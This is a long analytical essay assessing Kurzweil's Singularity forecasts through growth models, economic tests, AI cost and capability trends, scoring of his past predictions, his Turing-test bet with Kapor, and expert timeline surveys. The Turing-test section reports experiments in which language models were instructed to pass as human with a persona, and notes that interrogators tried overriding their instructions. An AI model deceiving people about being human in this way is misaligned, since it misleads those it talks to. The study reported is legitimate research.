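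The fit is less remarkable than it looks. If each gap between milestones is shorter than the one before by a constant factor r, the gaps form a geometric series. When the current gap has length g, all the gaps from now on add up to g·r/(r − 1). The rate, 1/g, therefore equals r/(r − 1) divided by the time left, which is Korotayev's formula. His constant of 2.054 corresponds to an r of about 1.95, so each gap is roughly half as long as the last. Modis's exponential curve describes nearly the same pattern, because he plotted change against the number of the milestone instead of the calendar year. That is why it also went to infinity at a finite date.

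The gaps in a list of great events will halve if its author remembers about one event for each halving of the distance to the present. Modis himself raised the possibility that the crowding of recent events might be an effect of memory, since people know more about recent events and fewer old ones stand out. An acquaintance had told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the internet, and he doubted that anyone would think so in a thousand years. If memory does explain the crowding, the agreement between Modis and Panov mainly shows that two scholars working around 2000 had a similar sense of what matters.

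The date also depends on the last few entries, because a milestone from a million years ago fits a singularity in 2029 or 2129 equally well. Panov's own method gave 2004 for his list. Other ways of counting show no acceleration. According to Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*, the physicist Jonathan Huebner concluded that the rate of innovation peaked in 1873 or 1916, depending on the measure.

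Critics sometimes confuse exponential growth with hyperbolic growth. Kurzweil has said that the next twenty years' worth of progress will take fourteen years and the twenty after that only seven. In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, the historian Michael Bess keeps halving the time, and after fifteen steps all the change of the twentieth century fits into eight hours, which he rightly calls absurd. But a rate of progress that doubles every decade would also produce figures close to fourteen and seven. The later steps would then shrink much more slowly, and the fifteenth would take about eleven months. Bess's argument refutes hyperbolic growth, which Kurzweil does not defend.

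World population provides better evidence of long-run acceleration, because it counts everyone and so doesn't depend on a judgment of what is important. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues showed that population since the first century had followed a hyperbola that would reach infinity on 13 November 2026. In Korotayev's version, the number of people is 215 billion divided by (2027 − year). That gives 3.8 billion for 1970, which is about right, and 107 billion for 2025, when the actual population was a little over 8 billion.

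The usual explanation for the hyperbola is a feedback loop much like Kurzweil's. More people had more ideas, better ideas produced more food, and more food supported more people. The long-run acceleration looks real, but the loop behind it broke down within a generation, around 1970, because families that grew richer began to have fewer children. Korotayev therefore takes 2029 as the approximate point where acceleration turns to slowing, and he thinks the slowing has already begun. A researcher interviewed by Technology Networks put the turn at 2018 and expected another wave of acceleration to start in 2030 and end around 2106.

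### Where is the ceiling?

Modis has a more general objection, which is that all natural growth ends. If growth depends both on what already exists and on the room that remains, it follows a logistic curve:

X(t) = M/(1 + e^(−a(t − t₀)))

Here M is the ceiling, t₀ the midpoint and a the steepness. Early on, this S-shaped curve looks almost the same as an exponential. Modis calculated that the difference becomes clear at about 13 per cent of the ceiling, so a trend that has just begun to bend has about a sevenfold increase left. He concluded that computing power would end up at least 25 powers of ten below the 10⁵⁰ operations per second Kurzweil had projected.

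Kurzweil's reply appeared with Modis's chapter. He complained that Modis had taken the point about S-curves from Kurzweil's own book, which applies it only to single paradigms. He had never said that every exponential trend lasts. Modis's examples included car accidents, AIDS deaths and American GDP, and Kurzweil objected that none of these is an information technology. He considered even the number of internet users the wrong measure, because it cannot exceed the number of people, whereas the number of bits that a dollar can transmit has no such limit. He calculated that computation could still grow by a factor of trillions before reaching its physical limit.

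Modis had anticipated part of this. He argued that a chain of S-curves sits inside a larger S-curve, which also levels off. The two men therefore agree that there is a ceiling but disagree about its height, which early data cannot settle. A logistic curve describes well how growth ends but is a poor guide to when it will end, as Modis's own work shows. He calculated a ceiling of about 9 billion people from twentieth-century population figures, but when he fitted the same kind of curve to the past two thousand years, the ceiling rose to 1,750 billion. He also predicted that internet use outside America and the European Union would level off at a third of the population for some years. By 2024 the International Telecommunication Union counted 68 per cent of the world's people online.

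### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft and funded a large brain science institute, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves raised a different objection in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), an article for MIT Technology Review. They argued that the obstacle was scientific understanding. The further scientists go in explaining a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need for the next step, an effect Allen and Greaves called the "complexity brake". Progress in understanding minds should therefore slow down, however fast computers become.

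AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* sets out Allen's argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that there are three ways to get the software. Scientists could work out in detail how the brain thinks, but they had barely begun, and discoveries in neuroscience came irregularly. Engineers could copy a brain from scans, but scans don't show how each part behaves, so they would still need that detailed understanding. Researchers could also build something equivalent from scratch, but Allen saw no sign that AI research was improving exponentially, and he expected the complexity brake to slow it too. AI Impacts objected that the argument was entirely qualitative. An argument that progress is slow and that there is far to go cannot rule out a particular date unless someone measures both.

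Kurzweil (2011) answered within a week in *Kurzweil responds*, complaining that Allen appeared not to have read his book, since the article cited only the 2001 essay. His main argument was that the brain's design is much simpler than the brain itself. The design has to fit in the genome, which he estimated at about 50 million bytes once compressed, smaller than many commercial programs, with about half of that for the brain. He concluded that the brain's trillions of connections must come from repeating a limited number of patterns and from learning. He had made the same argument in his 2006 reply to Kelly.

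The size of the genome limits how long the description of the brain's design can be, so the brain cannot contain trillions of separately designed parts. But the design could still be hard to understand, and Allen's point was about that difficulty. A genome is a set of instructions for a living cell, which supplies the machinery to carry them out, and even a very short computer program can behave in ways that take years to analyse.

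Kurzweil also denied that software was standing still. His favourite example, which he used again in his reply to Modis, came from the German mathematician Martin Grötschel. A production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003, making it about 43 million times faster. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. The example refutes the idea that only hardware improves quickly, although one well-studied type of problem cannot represent all software.

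Later events supported Kurzweil's conclusion more than his reasoning. Developers trained neural networks by building them from scratch, the last route Allen mentioned, and still do not know in detail how they work. The complexity brake may well apply to understanding minds, including artificial ones. But Allen wrongly assumed that people must understand a mind before they can build something that does the same work.

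### More researchers for the same progress

Allen offered no measurements, but economists have since measured something close to his brake. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treated a technology's growth rate as the number of researchers working on it multiplied by the growth each one produces. Transistor density on chips grew by a steady 35 per cent or so a year from the early 1970s, but by 2014 keeping up that pace took about eighteen times as many researchers, so each one's contribution had fallen by about 7 per cent a year. Across the American economy, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity had fallen 41-fold.

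These figures contradict the step in Kurzweil's model that produces double exponential growth. In his equation, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the resources invested, so eighteen times the effort should have made chips improve eighteen times as fast, but they improved at the same rate as before. He could correctly reply that the exponential trend survived, and that his theory expects investment to grow. But the trend then lasts only while the number of human researchers keeps multiplying, and that number cannot rise eighteenfold every forty years for much longer. Continued growth would need another source of research labour.

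### Tests for an economic singularity

If technology as a whole were accelerating, we should see it in economic growth. In early 2001 Kurzweil wrote that the American economy could safely grow by more than 3.5 per cent a year. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, compared this with actual growth from 2002 to 2024. Annual growth exceeded 3.5 per cent only in 2004, during the housing boom, and in 2021, after the pandemic recession.

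Kurzweil acknowledged the puzzle in his 2024 book and blamed the statistics. GDP counts what people pay, so it misses most of the value of free services and of phones that outperform the multimillion-dollar computers of the 1960s. He estimated from the time Americans spend on social media that these services alone were worth over a trillion dollars a year to them. A trillion dollars was about 5 per cent of American GDP in 2019. Even if his estimate is right, it does not explain much, because spreading that amount over the fifteen years in which social media developed adds only about a third of a percentage point to annual growth.

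William Nordhaus, who won the Nobel prize in economics, devised a more systematic test in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). He defined a singularity as growth above 20 per cent a year and asked how it might come about. In his model, firms produce goods with labour, which hardly grows, and with "information capital" such as computers and software, which improves rapidly. The outcome depends on how readily firms can substitute one for the other, measured by the elasticity of substitution. If it is below 1, labour becomes the bottleneck and growth per person slows towards zero. If it is above 1, information capital gradually takes over production. Since the economy also produces information capital, more output then leads to more capital and still more output, and growth accelerates without limit.

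If the model is right, several signs should appear in the data before a singularity. Nordhaus looked for six of them in American statistics, most of which ended around 2014.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution above 1 | Close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth speeds up | It peaked in the 1950s and has been slow since 1970 | Failed |
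| Capital takes a growing share of income | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Passed |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | The ratio has drifted down since 1960 | Failed |
| Information capital is a growing share of all capital | Rising, mainly through software and other intellectual property | Passed |
| Industries that use computers show fast growth that the statistics miss elsewhere | No broad rise | Failed |

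He extrapolated the two trends that passed and found that capital would not dominate the economy until about 2100, and that information capital would not do so for more than a century.

The tests show convincingly that no economic singularity was under way by the mid-2010s, but they are weaker as a forecast. In Nordhaus's model, with an elasticity of 1.25 and information capital improving by 10 per cent a year, growth took about seventy years to become explosive. For much of that time an observer would have seen nothing unusual. Extending existing trends in a straight line also assumes that machines will not become better substitutes for workers, but AI developers are trying to make them so.

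### Why a cheap good can matter less

The economist John Quiggin pointed out another gap in 2005 and again in October 2026. A good that becomes very cheap may shrink as a share of the economy. If the price of computing falls a thousandfold and people buy about 32 times as much, spending on it falls to about a thirty-second of its old level. Growth in the whole economy is roughly an average of the growth in each part, weighted by spending. Computing that improves by 50 per cent a year therefore adds one percentage point to growth if it makes up 2 per cent of spending, but only a tenth of a point if its share drops to 0.2 per cent.

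Nordhaus tested for Quiggin's effect in 89 categories of American consumer spending going back to 1929 and found that it was small. Categories whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which reduced overall growth by about a tenth of a percentage point a year. Information technology has so far been an exception, since its share rose while its prices fell steadily.

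The effect could become larger if machines could make nearly everything. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* argues that even a mild preference for things made or done by people could keep most income flowing to human workers. Human work would stay scarce because the population limits the number of workers, while machines could multiply almost without limit and each extra item they made would matter less. On this view, technology could advance enormously while measured growth stayed modest. Nearly free medicine and energy would transform a society even if they made up almost none of its GDP, so slow GDP growth is better evidence against Kurzweil's economic claims than against his technological ones.

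### Feedback inside AI

The newest evidence comes from AI. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

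Better chips explain little of this. Their price-performance improves by about 50% a year, so a factor of nearly nine in the 13-fold annual fall must come from other sources, such as smaller models, better training and price competition. This supports what Kurzweil told Allen about software. It also means that calculations per dollar, which he used to set his dates, now does not capture most of the progress. But a 13-fold fall every year is still ordinary exponential change, and progress would be accelerating only if that factor rose over time.

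The cost of abilities that AI already had has also fallen. According to *A price list for 2036*, a blog post that summarises another paper, the price of AI text fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, while the prices of the leading companies' best models barely moved. The best models use more and more computation on each question, which absorbs the savings. Buyers seem to want more capable AI as well as cheaper AI, which may be why computing has not yet shrunk in the way Quiggin describes.

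Evidence that AI speeds up its own development is more recent and less certain. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision. The figure for February was under 1 per cent. Anthropic based these figures on ratings from its own models, and "led" is a matter of judgement, but an error large enough to erase the rise is hard to imagine.

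Automating a quarter of the work may increase its speed only modestly. If AI did 26 per cent of a fixed set of tasks instantly, and people did the rest at their old pace, the work would be done at most 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. Doubling the speed would require AI to take over half the tasks, and a tenfold gain would require nine-tenths. The gain could be larger if AI also does useful work that nobody would otherwise have attempted, or smaller if researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments to run. The trend in AI's share of the work matters more than its current level, because each further step towards full automation removes a larger fraction of the work still left to people.

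Whether this becomes a self-sustaining loop depends on whether research effort grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas. Bloom and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of how likely that is. For chips, each 1 per cent of improvement made the next 1 per cent about 0.2 per cent harder. If computers did the research and their effort grew in step with their performance, it would grow much faster than the difficulty, and progress would accelerate. For the American economy as a whole, each 1 per cent of productivity growth made the next about 3 per cent harder, so a research workforce that grew only as fast as productivity would not keep up with the rising difficulty.

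The comparison is crude, because a one percent gain in transistor density and a one percent gain in economic productivity are very different amounts of progress. It also leaves out the time needed to build factories and run experiments. But it suggests why feedback could be strong within AI and weak elsewhere. A software experiment may take hours and gives a clear score, while a drug trial takes years. A power station needs permits and construction, and people can learn much of what makes a business or hospital work better only by running one. For technology as a whole to accelerate, AI would have to speed up these slower activities too, or find ways around them.

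The economy had shown no clear break from its past by the beginning of 2026. FAI noted that most recent quarters had exceeded Kurzweil's 3.5 per cent, then fitted a standard model to American growth since late 2020 to see what would count as a departure. Annualised growth of 5 per cent in a quarter would be within the normal range. A single quarter at 10 per cent would be well outside the range expected 99 per cent of the time under the model. Unless the country was rebounding from a war, an epidemic or a financial crisis, such a quarter would be good evidence that AI had changed how fast the economy can grow.

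## How accurate have Kurzweil's forecasts been?

Kurzweil has published dated predictions since 1990, so people can check his method against events as well as economic theory. Most of these checks concern his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which describes life in 2009, in 2019 and at later dates up to 2099. Much of it is in the present tense, as if written in the year in question, so people have many definite statements to assess. Even so, estimates of his accuracy range from 7 per cent to 94 per cent.

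### Kurzweil marks his own predictions

The highest accuracy figure, 94 per cent, comes from Kurzweil himself. In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven predictions for 2009 that seemed to have failed, and Kurzweil replied that the book contained 108. *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, reports that he called 89 of them "entirely correct" and 13 "essentially correct", meaning that he expected them to come true within a few years. These two groups make up the 94 per cent. Of the rest, he said 3 were partly correct, 2 were about ten years early, and 1, which he described as tongue in cheek, was wrong. In a later review he counted 147 predictions for 2009 and called 115 entirely correct and 12 essentially correct, which together give the 86 per cent that his admirers usually quote.

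In the IEEE Spectrum article, John Rennie, a former editor of Scientific American, complained that Kurzweil's clearest successes were often unoriginal, and that most of his predictions had so many loopholes that hardly anything could refute them. In 1990, for example, Kurzweil forecast that portable computers would connect people wirelessly to libraries and databases around the world. About 2 million people had internet access that year, and 124 million had it by 2000. But the French were already using almost three million terminals on Minitel, a state-backed telephone network, to look up numbers, buy train tickets and chat with strangers. Kurzweil still deserves some credit, because confidently forecasting this for the United States was risky. In 1987 the New York Times had described the same vision as illusory there.

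### What outside assessors found

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, organised the first large independent check, reported in *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013). He first marked ten randomly chosen predictions and found five true to some extent, four false to some extent and one impossible to classify. Because one person's judgement is unreliable, he then split the book's forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers to mark them as true, weakly true, impossible to decide, weakly false or false. A separate group of volunteers, working through a website called Youtopia, did the same and gave much harsher marks.

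In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019. Of the 46 people who signed up, 34 returned their marks, and 24 of those marked every statement. Together they made 3,078 judgements. He had told them to ignore how obvious or daring a prediction was, as well as anything the pandemic had changed since 2019.

| Verdict | 2009, Armstrong's volunteers | 2009, Youtopia volunteers | 2019 |
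|---|---|---|---|
| True or weakly true | 42% | 30% | 24% |
| Cannot decide | 12% | 13% | 10% |
| False or weakly false | 46% | 57% | 65% |

The ratings for 2019 were also more emphatic. About half were "false", 15 per cent were "weakly false", and "true" and "weakly true" each made up about 12 per cent.

The assessors for 2019 disagreed a fair amount. Armstrong measured this with the standard deviation of their marks, which would be 0 if everyone gave the same answer, 1.4 if they spread evenly over all five possible answers, and 2 if half said "true" and half said "false". The average was 0.97. The most disputed prediction scored 1.7, probably because people read phrases such as "everywhere" and "rarely an issue" differently. All the assessors agreed on five predictions, and they marked each of them "false". Kurzweil's predictions about virtual reality, which he had expected to be part of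 everyday life by then, did especially badly.

The lowest figure comes from a software engineer who compared the records of well-known futurists. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, had publicised the 86 per cent figure and pointed to a list of Kurzweil's predictions on Wikipedia. The engineer checked that list and found 7 per cent of the predictions accurate. By the same standard, the physicist Michio Kaku scored 3 per cent and the futurist Patrick Dixon 10 per cent, so Kurzweil's score was typical for a futurist.

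These percentages have no natural baseline for comparison. Random guesses would be right less than half the time, because the predictions are specific and could fail in many ways. Armstrong therefore considered even 30 per cent respectable, and called Kurzweil an "acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". It would be better to compare Kurzweil's predictions with what other well-informed people expected in 1999, but nobody collected their forecasts at the time.

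### How the wording changes the score

Kurzweil's accuracy score depends partly on how assessors divide his text into predictions. He wrote that by 2009 "intelligent roads are in use, primarily for long-distance travel", and added that local roads were still mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the claim about intelligent roads false and the claim about local roads true. The passage therefore scored 50 per cent, although its only bold claim had failed. As a single prediction, it would have scored zero. Splitting can also lower Kurzweil's score. If three statements depend on a fourth and the fourth is wrong, an assessor who separates them records four failures, while Kurzweil might record one. Different assessors have counted 108, 147 and 172 predictions for 2009 in the same book.

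The accuracy of Kurzweil's forecast about personal computers depends on how its vague words are read. He wrote that in 2009 they would come in many shapes and sizes, which was true, that they would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and that people would "typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies", linked in a network. A dozen is at least imaginable if every microprocessor counts as a computer, since a phone, a music player and a bank card with a chip would make three, but the prediction was far off if "computer" has its everyday meaning. One commenter on Armstrong's results suspected that Kurzweil calls anything on sale "common", however few people own it. Kurzweil's defence of another prediction supports this. He had forecast glasses that project images into the wearer's eyes, and when challenged he replied that such products existed and that he had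 never said they would be common.

Kurzweil predicted that software for translating telephone calls between people who speak different languages would be "commonly used" in 2009. He defended the prediction by pointing to smartphone apps that appeared at the very end of that year, but translation good enough for ordinary conversation arrived only in the late 2010s. Someone who wants to know where technology is heading could fairly call the prediction a success despite the delay, but it would be a failure for an inventor planning a product. IEEE Spectrum made the same point about anyone who had planned a business around his predictions of speech translation or self-driving cars.

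Sometimes a prediction comes true for reasons that have little to do with the forecast. Kurzweil expected most meetings and teaching to take place remotely by 2019. This had not happened by the end of that year, but it did a few months later, when the pandemic closed offices and schools. The technology had been good enough for years, but most people preferred to meet in person.

In other cases the wording was clear and Kurzweil had the facts wrong. He insisted in 2010 that many, if not most, of the chips then being made were three-dimensional. A 2008 market survey had projected that even by 2015 such chips would make up only about a quarter of the memory market and 6 per cent of the rest. In 2001 he wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to life expectancy every year, and that "we will be adding more than a year every year within ten years". The real gain then was about 0.2 years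 per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and much of the global gain came from poor countries catching up.

These differences explain most of the gap between 86 per cent and 42 per cent, because Kurzweil and Armstrong's volunteers were assessing the same chapter. The 7 per cent figure is harder to compare, since the Wikipedia list draws on several of Kurzweil's books. It is still a reason for caution about the 86 per cent, because it comes from an independent reader who checked the list Diamandis offered in support of that number. The outside assessments have their own bias. The volunteers were probably less charitable to Kurzweil than he was to himself, and some may not have known which products were already on the market. But that lack of knowledge could hardly account for the gap between 86 per cent and 42, let alone 30.

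### Better at software than at bodies and machines

Kurzweil did best on software and communications. One reader who had graded some of the predictions noted, in a discussion of Armstrong's results, that Kurzweil overestimated changes in hardware and biology but was generally much better on software. By 2019 computers could transcribe speech and translate conversations, and neural networks were in wide use. Few people in 1999 would have expected this from the methods then available. But processors were still made of silicon rather than carbon nanotubes, virtual reality was not part of daily life, and cancer was still a major cause of death. Kurzweil had also expected the American economy and stock market to grow continuously until 2019, but the financial crisis of 2008 interrupted that growth.

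The pattern makes sense because a working program can be copied to a billion phones at almost no cost, while a drug has to go through trials, a new kind of chip needs a new kind of factory, and people have to want a headset before they will wear one. Kurzweil tended to treat an invention as if it had already spread. This casts more doubt on his forecast for 2045, which depends on nanorobots in the brain, than on his forecast for 2029, which is mainly about software.

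Some readers think Kurzweil is right about what will happen and wrong only about when. If he is always about ten years early, human-level AI would arrive in 2039 instead of 2029. If everything takes twice as long as he expects, the thirty years he forecast in 1999 would become sixty, and human-level AI would arrive in 2059. Armstrong suggested scoring the 2019 predictions again in 2029 and 2039 to test both ideas. Kurzweil's timing errors may follow no consistent pattern, and the best evidence about his 2029 forecast now comes from progress in AI.

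### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

Kurzweil has bet on the 2029 date. In *Bet 1* (2002), the first wager on a site run by the Long Now Foundation, Mitchell Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus, bet him 20,000 dollars that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. The money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins.

Turing suggested that his test should last five minutes but left many other details open, so the bettors had to work out their own version. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, published the rules. A committee of three, one member for each side and one neutral, chooses three human judges and three human "foils" who compete with the computer to seem human. Each judge exchanges text messages with each of the four candidates for two hours, which makes 24 hours of interviews in all. To pass, the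 computer must meet two conditions:

- At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
- Each judge ranks the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

Even if the computer were so good that the judges could only rank the candidates at random, it would fail the ranking condition in about 44 per cent of trials. A session has at least three trials, and the published rules do not say how many the computer has to pass. The committee will have to decide that, and its decision could affect the result as much as the quality of the computer does.

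The bet still appears to be open. Kurzweil may call for a test before the final one in 2029 if he finds the money. In 2014 the organisers of another contest declared that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. Business Insider's *Ray Kurzweil Says He Didn't Actually Win The Longest-Running Bet* (2014) reported that Kurzweil did not claim victory. He published a transcript to show how poor the program was. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he expected a long period of dubious claims before a machine really passed.

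### Machines that pass as people

Recent claims are much less dubious. For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), Jones and Bergen ran about a thousand games with American students and paid online participants. In each game, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then had to say which was the person. Some models were told only to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others were also told to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. A later experiment with 205 new participants extended the games to fifteen minutes. The figures below show how often interrogators mistook the machine for the person. Random guessing would give 50 per cent.

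| System | Five minutes | Fifteen minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% | not tested |
| ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot | 23% | 17% |

Interrogators could usually spot ELIZA, so they were not just guessing. With the persona, GPT-4.5 seemed human more often than the real people did. This result would not win the bet, though. Kapor's judges would have two hours with each candidate, whereas interrogators in the longer experiment had fifteen minutes to split between two. The judges would probably also be better at telling machines from people. Jones and Bergen found that the most successful interrogators typed nonsense or tried to override the machine's instructions, but few people thought to do either.

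The results also weaken Kurzweil's argument that a machine could pass a valid test only by mastering language and common sense. He was right that it would have to hide some of its abilities, because not knowing something was one of the best clues that a witness was human. But GPT-4.5 failed against the students until it was given a few lines of advice about its personality, so general mastery did not make the difference. Only 12 per cent of interrogators asked about knowledge or reasoning, while far more made small talk. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test now measures likeness to humans more than intelligence. A two-hour test with expert judges would demand more, but a machine might still fail it because it imitated a person badly.

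### AI in December 2026

If AI is judged by its abilities instead of its conversation, it is far ahead of people in some fields. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described it that month in *The Mathocalypse*. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, was also found with AI and appeared in November. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98 per cent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of problems meant to challenge professional mathematicians.

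Specialists did not expect this so soon. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 when machines would be able to do 39 tasks. The researchers gave most of the tasks an even chance within ten years. They expected a handful to take longer, including solving a problem like the Riemann hypothesis, which carries a million-dollar Millennium Prize, but that task took three years.

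Progress in software has also been fast. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, times human experts on tasks and finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. When a panel of experts began forecasting this figure on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR estimated the figure for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours. By December the best models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, though not always with 80 per cent reliability.

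OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that AGI had arrived, according to Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers. That claim is hard to defend under Kurzweil's definition, which requires a computer to do basically anything a human can. In November 2026, Epoch AI found that no model could do the organisation's own work to the standard of its staff.

A model's success in mathematics is a poor guide to how well it will do other work. A machine can check whether a proof is valid, whereas writing a research report requires judgement about what matters. The deadline for Kurzweil's forecast is three years away, and to meet it, models need to improve most at work that nobody can grade automatically.

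### What forecasters expect

Expert opinion has moved a long way towards Kurzweil. He recalls that the average estimate at the Stanford conference was that human-level AI was a hundred years away. Grace and colleagues later asked researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Researchers gave this an even chance by 2061 in the 2016 survey and by 2060 in the 2022 survey, but in 2023 the date moved 13 years earlier, to 2047.

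These dates depend heavily on how the question is asked. When Grace and colleagues asked about every occupation instead of every task, the even-odds date moved to 2116, although an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks. Researchers asked to name the year in which they would give machines an even chance put it 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. Either date is well after 2029, but survey results that can shift by decades with the wording cannot establish precisely how early Kurzweil's forecast is.

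The best recent survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In April and May, it polled AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The survey counts a system as AGI only if it is commercially available and outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed.

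| Survey | What has to happen | Median or even-odds date |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026, experts | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists, as defined above | 2050, if before 2100 |
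| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026, superforecasters | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |

The surveys asked different people about different events, so the 2050 date does not mean that experts became more sceptical after 2023. But the panel did expect AGI later than Kurzweil does. Assuming that AGI comes this century, the median expert gave it only a one-in-four chance by 2039, ten years after his date.

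The panel may be too cautious. It answered before the autumn's proofs, and within three weeks METR's measurement had nearly exceeded its forecast for the whole of 2026. The median expert also expected models to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success only by 2030, while the median superforecaster said 2028. However, the definition of AGI covers every non-physical occupation, so one occupation that is hard to automate could delay AGI by years after AI had transformed the rest.

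People who follow AI more closely tend to give earlier dates, though they have revised them in both directions. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, tracked several of them using a looser definition, under which machines can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. Two of the best known, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again at the start of 2026. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) moved them slightly earlier still mid-year. Its model forecasts a narrower milestone, an AI so useful for programming that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using it.

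Forecasters on the public prediction site Metaculus come closest to Kurzweil. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, which collected forecasts by people who define AGI differently, reports that in February 2026 they gave AGI a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2029 and an even chance by 2033. They were far more confident that Kurzweil would win his bet with Kapor. In October 2025 they put the chance of a pass at 85 per cent on Barnett's question about the bet, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020).

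## Why did so many scientists and writers dismiss the idea?

Many people who rejected the Singularity in the 2000s did so without arguing about transistors or doubling times. They thought it sounded like a religion, suspected that its proponents had chosen dates early enough to save their own lives, or noticed that Kurzweil had things to sell. Each suspicion has some basis, but they all concern the people making the forecast. They are relevant to how far to trust Kurzweil, and much less relevant to what computers will be able to do.

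### The rapture of the nerds

The best-known insult came from the science-fiction writer Ken MacLeod, who called the Singularity "the rapture for nerds". Some evangelical Christians believe that Jesus will carry the faithful up to heaven and leave everyone else behind, and MacLeod's joke was that computer enthusiasts expected much the same from a machine. The science journalist John Horgan made the comparison seriously, writing in 2008 that the Singularity was a religious vision, not a scientific one, and that engineers should be working on poverty and disease instead of escapist fantasies. In Scientific American he called it a cult and described the 2008 Singularity Summit, where he had debated Kurzweil, as "a revival meeting for the faithful".

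In his 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI*, the religion scholar Robert Geraci argued that Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec followed the pattern of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. In those texts, a perfect world is about to replace this one, and people receive new bodies fit to live in it.

The resemblance to religion is easy to see. Kurzweil offers an escape from death. According to a New York Times article that Horgan quoted, he intends to live for hundreds of years and to resurrect the dead, including his own father. He also gives a date for the Singularity. His fellow believers have held conferences and are called Singularitarians, whom Kurzweil defines as people who understand the Singularity and have reflected on what it means for their own lives. Few engineering forecasts involve that kind of reflection. The American Scholar's *We Are the Borg*, a review of his 2024 book,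 remarks that he always capitalises "Singularity", "like the Rapture".

Kurzweil answers that his predictions come from data showing a century of exponential improvement in computing, and that critics doubt them because they expect linear progress. He came to forecasting through planning products, not through a search for faith. He is also not embarrassed about wanting to live. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of* quotes him asking, "Why would anyone ever choose to die?" He thinks most people who are not in terrible pain would agree with him. Some reviewers took his side. Philosophy Now's *The Singularity Is Near by Ray Kurzweil* rejected the label "cyber cult guru" and praised the book's voluminous notes, though the reviewer did not find all of his arguments convincing.

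His answer is adequate for only part of the forecast. Data on computing can support a prediction about computing, but not a prediction that his father will be resurrected. The religious features belong mostly to the 2045 forecast, in which people merge with machines and live indefinitely. The 2029 forecast of human-level AI includes no salvation, and a person can believe it with dread. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, at first wanted to hasten the Singularity, which he described as a secular and non-mystical event. Within eight months he had begun to worry that a very intelligent machine might not be benevolent, and he became the best-known person predicting disaster. A wish for comfort cannot explain that belief, although religions have also predicted many disasters.

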